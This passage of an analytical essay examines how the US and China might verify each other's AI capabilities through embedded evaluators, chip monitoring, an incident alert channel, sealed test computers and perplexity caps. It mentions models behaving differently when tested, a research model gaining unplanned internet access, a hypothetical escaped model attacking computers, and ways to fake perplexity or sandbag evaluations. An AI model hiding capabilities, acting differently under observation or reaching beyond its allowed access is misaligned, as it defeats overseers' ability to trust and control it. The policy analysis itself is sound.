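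Published scores are also the easiest evidence to distort. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro implied that it was two months behind American models, while CAISI's tests implied eight months. A company that fears regulation could instead understate its model's abilities, by testing a dangerous ability half-heartedly and reporting that the model lacks it.

### Testing with a rival

British and American government testers could examine Kimi K3 soon after its release. Testing closed models requires the developer's cooperation, which American companies give these testers. An international network of government testing institutes, set up in 2024, has run joint tests, but China was not among its founders.

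Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would cover testing methods, and each government could still keep its companies' results secret.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend only a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers, such as cyberattacks, misuse of AI to make weapons and unreliable systems. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

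If both countries measured hacking ability in the same way, each would be less likely to misread the other's published results. But a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them, so the testers would have to share their methods while keeping the questions private. Some questions are also dangerous to publish, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains some of the instructions for making one.

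### Chips and data centres, with permission

Satellites can give a fair estimate of how much hardware a large data centre holds, but only someone with access can find out what the hardware is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers with legal protection. Some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet, and some hasn't been seriously tested against attempts to defeat it.

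*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but that physical inspection of data centres can often take their place. Governments could therefore start now with the methods that expose the most, but they would have to wait for the less revealing methods that better fit Coe and Vaynman's condition.

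In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a less intrusive check in which chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are processing. The fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if the weights change, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The developer also keeps a record of the training run. Inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen pieces of that record and check that they get the same fingerprints.

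Random checks can be effective. If 2 per cent of a data centre's work is undeclared, inspectors who check ten random pieces have an 18 per cent chance of finding some of it. If they check a hundred, the chance is 87 per cent.

Chip monitoring only works on chips that inspectors know about, and a hidden site could still be big enough to train a very capable model. Monitoring would therefore reduce uncertainty about a rival's pace much more than about its best model. As of December 2026, no agreement in force lets the United States and China inspect each other's AI data centres.

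### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In autumn 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed giving outside evaluators the same sort of access to a laboratory that its employees have. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), suggests a law with five elements:

- developers would have to assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders would test the models and audit the developers;
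- evaluators would work inside the laboratories;
- speed limits would prevent AI from improving itself without restraint, perhaps by making a developer wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped build the next;
- the government could control the pace at the frontier and block risky training.

Some transparency measures have begun without a law. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord advocates similar steps for the rest of the industry. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has announced a pilot "towards embedded evaluations" with OpenAI. A law looks less likely for now. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

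Embedded evaluators are the most promising of these measures for estimating capability, because they could see the companies' internal models. They could also see how much of the research those models are doing, which is the best available indicator of the pace of progress. If the evaluators reported to an American agency, the US government would no longer have to rely on the companies' own claims about a breakthrough. Publishing a summary of their findings might also make the companies worry less about one another.

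They might not reassure Beijing. In the earlier example, Chinese leaders see a 40 per cent chance that an American laboratory is close to a system that could disarm China, and would order sabotage at any chance above 25 per cent. Suppose an embedded evaluator reports that the laboratory isn't close, and that an honest evaluator would miss the danger one time in ten and never raise a false alarm. If the Chinese leaders were sure the evaluator was honest, their estimate would fall to about 6 per cent. If they thought the evaluator was equally likely to be honest or to say whatever Washington wanted, it would fall only to about 27 per cent, and they would still order the sabotage.

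No American laboratory will give a Chinese evaluator the same access as an employee, although that would be the obvious remedy. Linwei Ding had such access when he copied Google's documents. American evaluators pose a smaller risk of the same kind, since each is one more person who could leak something or whose account a spy could break into.

A company could also deceive its evaluators by keeping a project on computers they don't know about. An evaluator would notice this more easily than someone studying satellite images, because employees talk and the company has to account for its spending. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

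The positions in Amodei's essay may limit its effect abroad. He supports coordinating with China on safety, but he also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the United States should keep its export controls. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the evaluators are there to make an American victory safer.

### The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

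The first official American-Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both countries now send senior officials and technical experts.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to try again to hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. Semafor reported that Bessent told CNBC the aim was best practices that would keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". Rivals can cooperate on that without telling each other how good their own models are.

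In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal did not include chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Beijing agreed within a week, and on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

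*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' differing descriptions of the agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but a Chinese analyst who took the term in its usual sense might think Washington expected superintelligence soon. The term seems poorly chosen for an agreement meant, in Bessent's phrase, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

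By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and talked about superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting.

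Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can easily check the other's compliance, because a human who approves every recommendation in two seconds would still count as involved.

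An alert channel reduces uncertainty about the cause of an event, and perhaps about a rival's intentions. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American computers, a prompt warning could stop Washington from treating the attack as an act of war.

But a government that sends an alert also reveals that it has a model capable of causing the incident and that its safeguards failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It isn't clear whether an incident like that would require an alert under the new agreement. If it did, Beijing would learn from the alert that OpenAI had a powerful internal model.

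A government could also abuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as an accident, or it could decline to answer. Governments set up hotlines for moments like the one in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, but China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary afterwards.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Ideally, a laboratory could prove something about a model without revealing it. Physicists have worked on a similar problem in nuclear disarmament, where an inspector must confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature* in 2014. The owner secretly loads a set of detectors with the negative image of a genuine warhead, and the inspector shines neutrons through the object onto those detectors. The two images cancel out if the object is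 genuine, so the inspector sees a blank, while a fake leaves a visible difference. The owner can't adjust the negatives to suit a fake, because the inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on a warhead already known to be genuine.

Rival governments might test an AI model on a sealed computer that both had examined beforehand. The developer would load the model and publish its digital fingerprint, and the computer would run an agreed test and release only the score. The rival would learn what the model can do but almost nothing about how it works. Prototypes of the components exist, but no two rival governments trust such a machine, and purely mathematical proofs about a model's calculations are still far too slow for the largest systems.

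However well the machine worked, its results would apply only to the model the developer chose to load. A laboratory that wanted to look harmless could load last year's model, so the sealed test must be combined with data centre monitoring.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's work on conditional disclosure deals with a different obstacle, the risk that a true statement will help the rival who hears it. In the earlier example of a secret plan of attack, B expected 0.5 from a fight in which A didn't know the plan, and A expected 0.3. Suppose A promises that if B proves it has the plan, A will give B 0.55 and won't use what it has learned. B gains 0.05 by accepting, and A keeps 0.45, which is 0.15 more than it expected from the fight.

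Once A knows the plan, it can prepare for it and expect 0.5 from fighting, more than the 0.45 it promised to accept. B can foresee this, so it will stay silent unless the promise is binding, as it is for DiGiovanni and Clifton's computer agents. Two governments might come closer to a binding promise if the sealed computer revealed to A only that B was strong, and only after both had signed the terms.

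### Trading knowledge for restraint

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager suggest in *The IAEA Solution* (2022) that a country leading a dangerous technology race could share knowledge with those behind it if they agreed to stop racing. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and can get help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the paper is named after, inspects their facilities.

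In an invented example, a laggard has a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and must spend 5 to race, so racing is worth 5 to it on average. Its racing also exposes the leader to accidents and theft, from which the leader loses 8 on average. If the laggard agrees not to race in return for knowledge worth 6 to it, and the leader loses 4 in advantage by sharing that knowledge, the trade leaves both better off.

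But suppose the same knowledge would double the laggard's chance of winning. Racing would then be worth 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15, and the laggard would take the knowledge and keep racing. The leader therefore has to share things that are useful but don't help anyone catch up, or hand over the knowledge in instalments while inspectors check that the laggard has stopped racing.

AI rivals might trade methods for guarding model weights or spotting dangerous behaviour. Even these can help a racer, because a developer that can control its models better can also sell them more widely. Chips are worse to trade. The Carnegie Endowment wants Washington to reject any deal that eases export controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. That seems right while nobody can check the promises, since China would keep the chips even if it broke its word. Renting out computing power in American data centres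 would be safer, because the owner can switch it off.

### A limit measured in perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposes using a model's perplexity after pretraining as a shared measure of AI progress. To calculate it, a developer splits a text into tokens, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, its surprise is −ln *p*. The average surprise over a long text is called the loss, and

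perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own private code, kept out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. This is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

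Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. A competitor who had assumed the old trend had continued would have badly underestimated OpenAI.

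Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed similar limits in an essay on 30 November. They want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Rupture Brief points out that the essay names no outside verifier.

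Perplexity has one advantage over chip counts, which is that it also reflects better algorithms and data, which outsiders can't see. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute, for roughly this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and several objections. He said that each company tests on its own code, so their numbers aren't comparable. He also said that if the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which comes later, and he thinks this "may be a more dangerous path". *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites his point that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

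Even small differences between companies' code could make their losses hard to compare. If the code differed enough to shift the loss by 0.05, that would correspond to about four months of progress at the pace since early 2026, which is most of the lead that some analysts credit to the United States. At the older pace, it would correspond to more than two years. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make a common test set. This is probably true, at least for companies in one country.

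Reinforcement learning is harder to account for because it can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had about the same pretraining loss, so a rival that knew only the loss could not have told them apart, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the capability index that Kaplan used. If this is the same scale on which Anthropic measured a trend of 13.6 points a year, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 19 months of progress at that rate.

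*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how quickly models improve when perplexity stays the same. Among open-weight models that reason step by step, those with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best models overall, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If this applied to the leading American companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would probably also work harder on whatever the cap did not cover.

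### Can a number that companies can fake help rivals?

A limit gives companies a reason to make their models look less capable. In a deliberately silly example from Larsen and colleagues, a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z, so the first such token in a text would make its perplexity infinite.

A subtler trick might be enough to hide a model's capability. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.76, but for one token in every hundred it gives the correct answer a millionth of the probability it should. This adds 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.14, to the loss, raising it to 0.90. That is about the same as GPT-4o's loss, although the model is as capable as before on the other 99 tokens.

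Larsen and colleagues expect competent auditors to catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by retraining the model briefly to see whether hidden abilities appear. They are less sure about changes made in good faith that distort the measure, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Still, they support the proposal if a reasonable third party acts as judge, because it would slow development somewhat and the companies could improve the standard later.

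Their other main worry is that, under a cap, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that their companies weren't allowed to use. Every company's models might then be at the same permitted level while their stocks of unused methods differed widely. Each company would know its own stock but have to guess its rivals', so it could misjudge who was ahead. If the agreement broke down, whoever had the largest stock could pull far ahead within weeks, and a thief could take all of it at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms, though that limit would be much harder to monitor than the cap.

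A flawed measure can still be informative if its readers know how flawed it is. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be level with you or a year ahead, and reports that it is level. If one in five companies that were a year ahead would fake such a report, the chance that the rival is really ahead falls from 50 to 17 per cent. If four in five would fake it, the chance falls only to 44 per cent. The report is useful in both cases, but a government or company that assumes the lower rate of faking when the higher one is true will feel much safer than it is.

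Auditors and embedded evaluators could keep that error small among the American companies, which operate under the same laws, hire from one another and use one another's products. Better information might still lead companies in a very close race to act more recklessly, though a common limit would reduce that danger if the companies trusted it.

Perplexity would be less useful to Washington and Beijing. Anyone can calculate it for a Chinese model with published weights, as Ivanov did, so American analysts don't need an agreement to get it. Chinese analysts can't calculate it for a closed American model and would have to accept a number that OpenAI measured on its own secret code. Neither side could use perplexity to find a model that the other had not declared.
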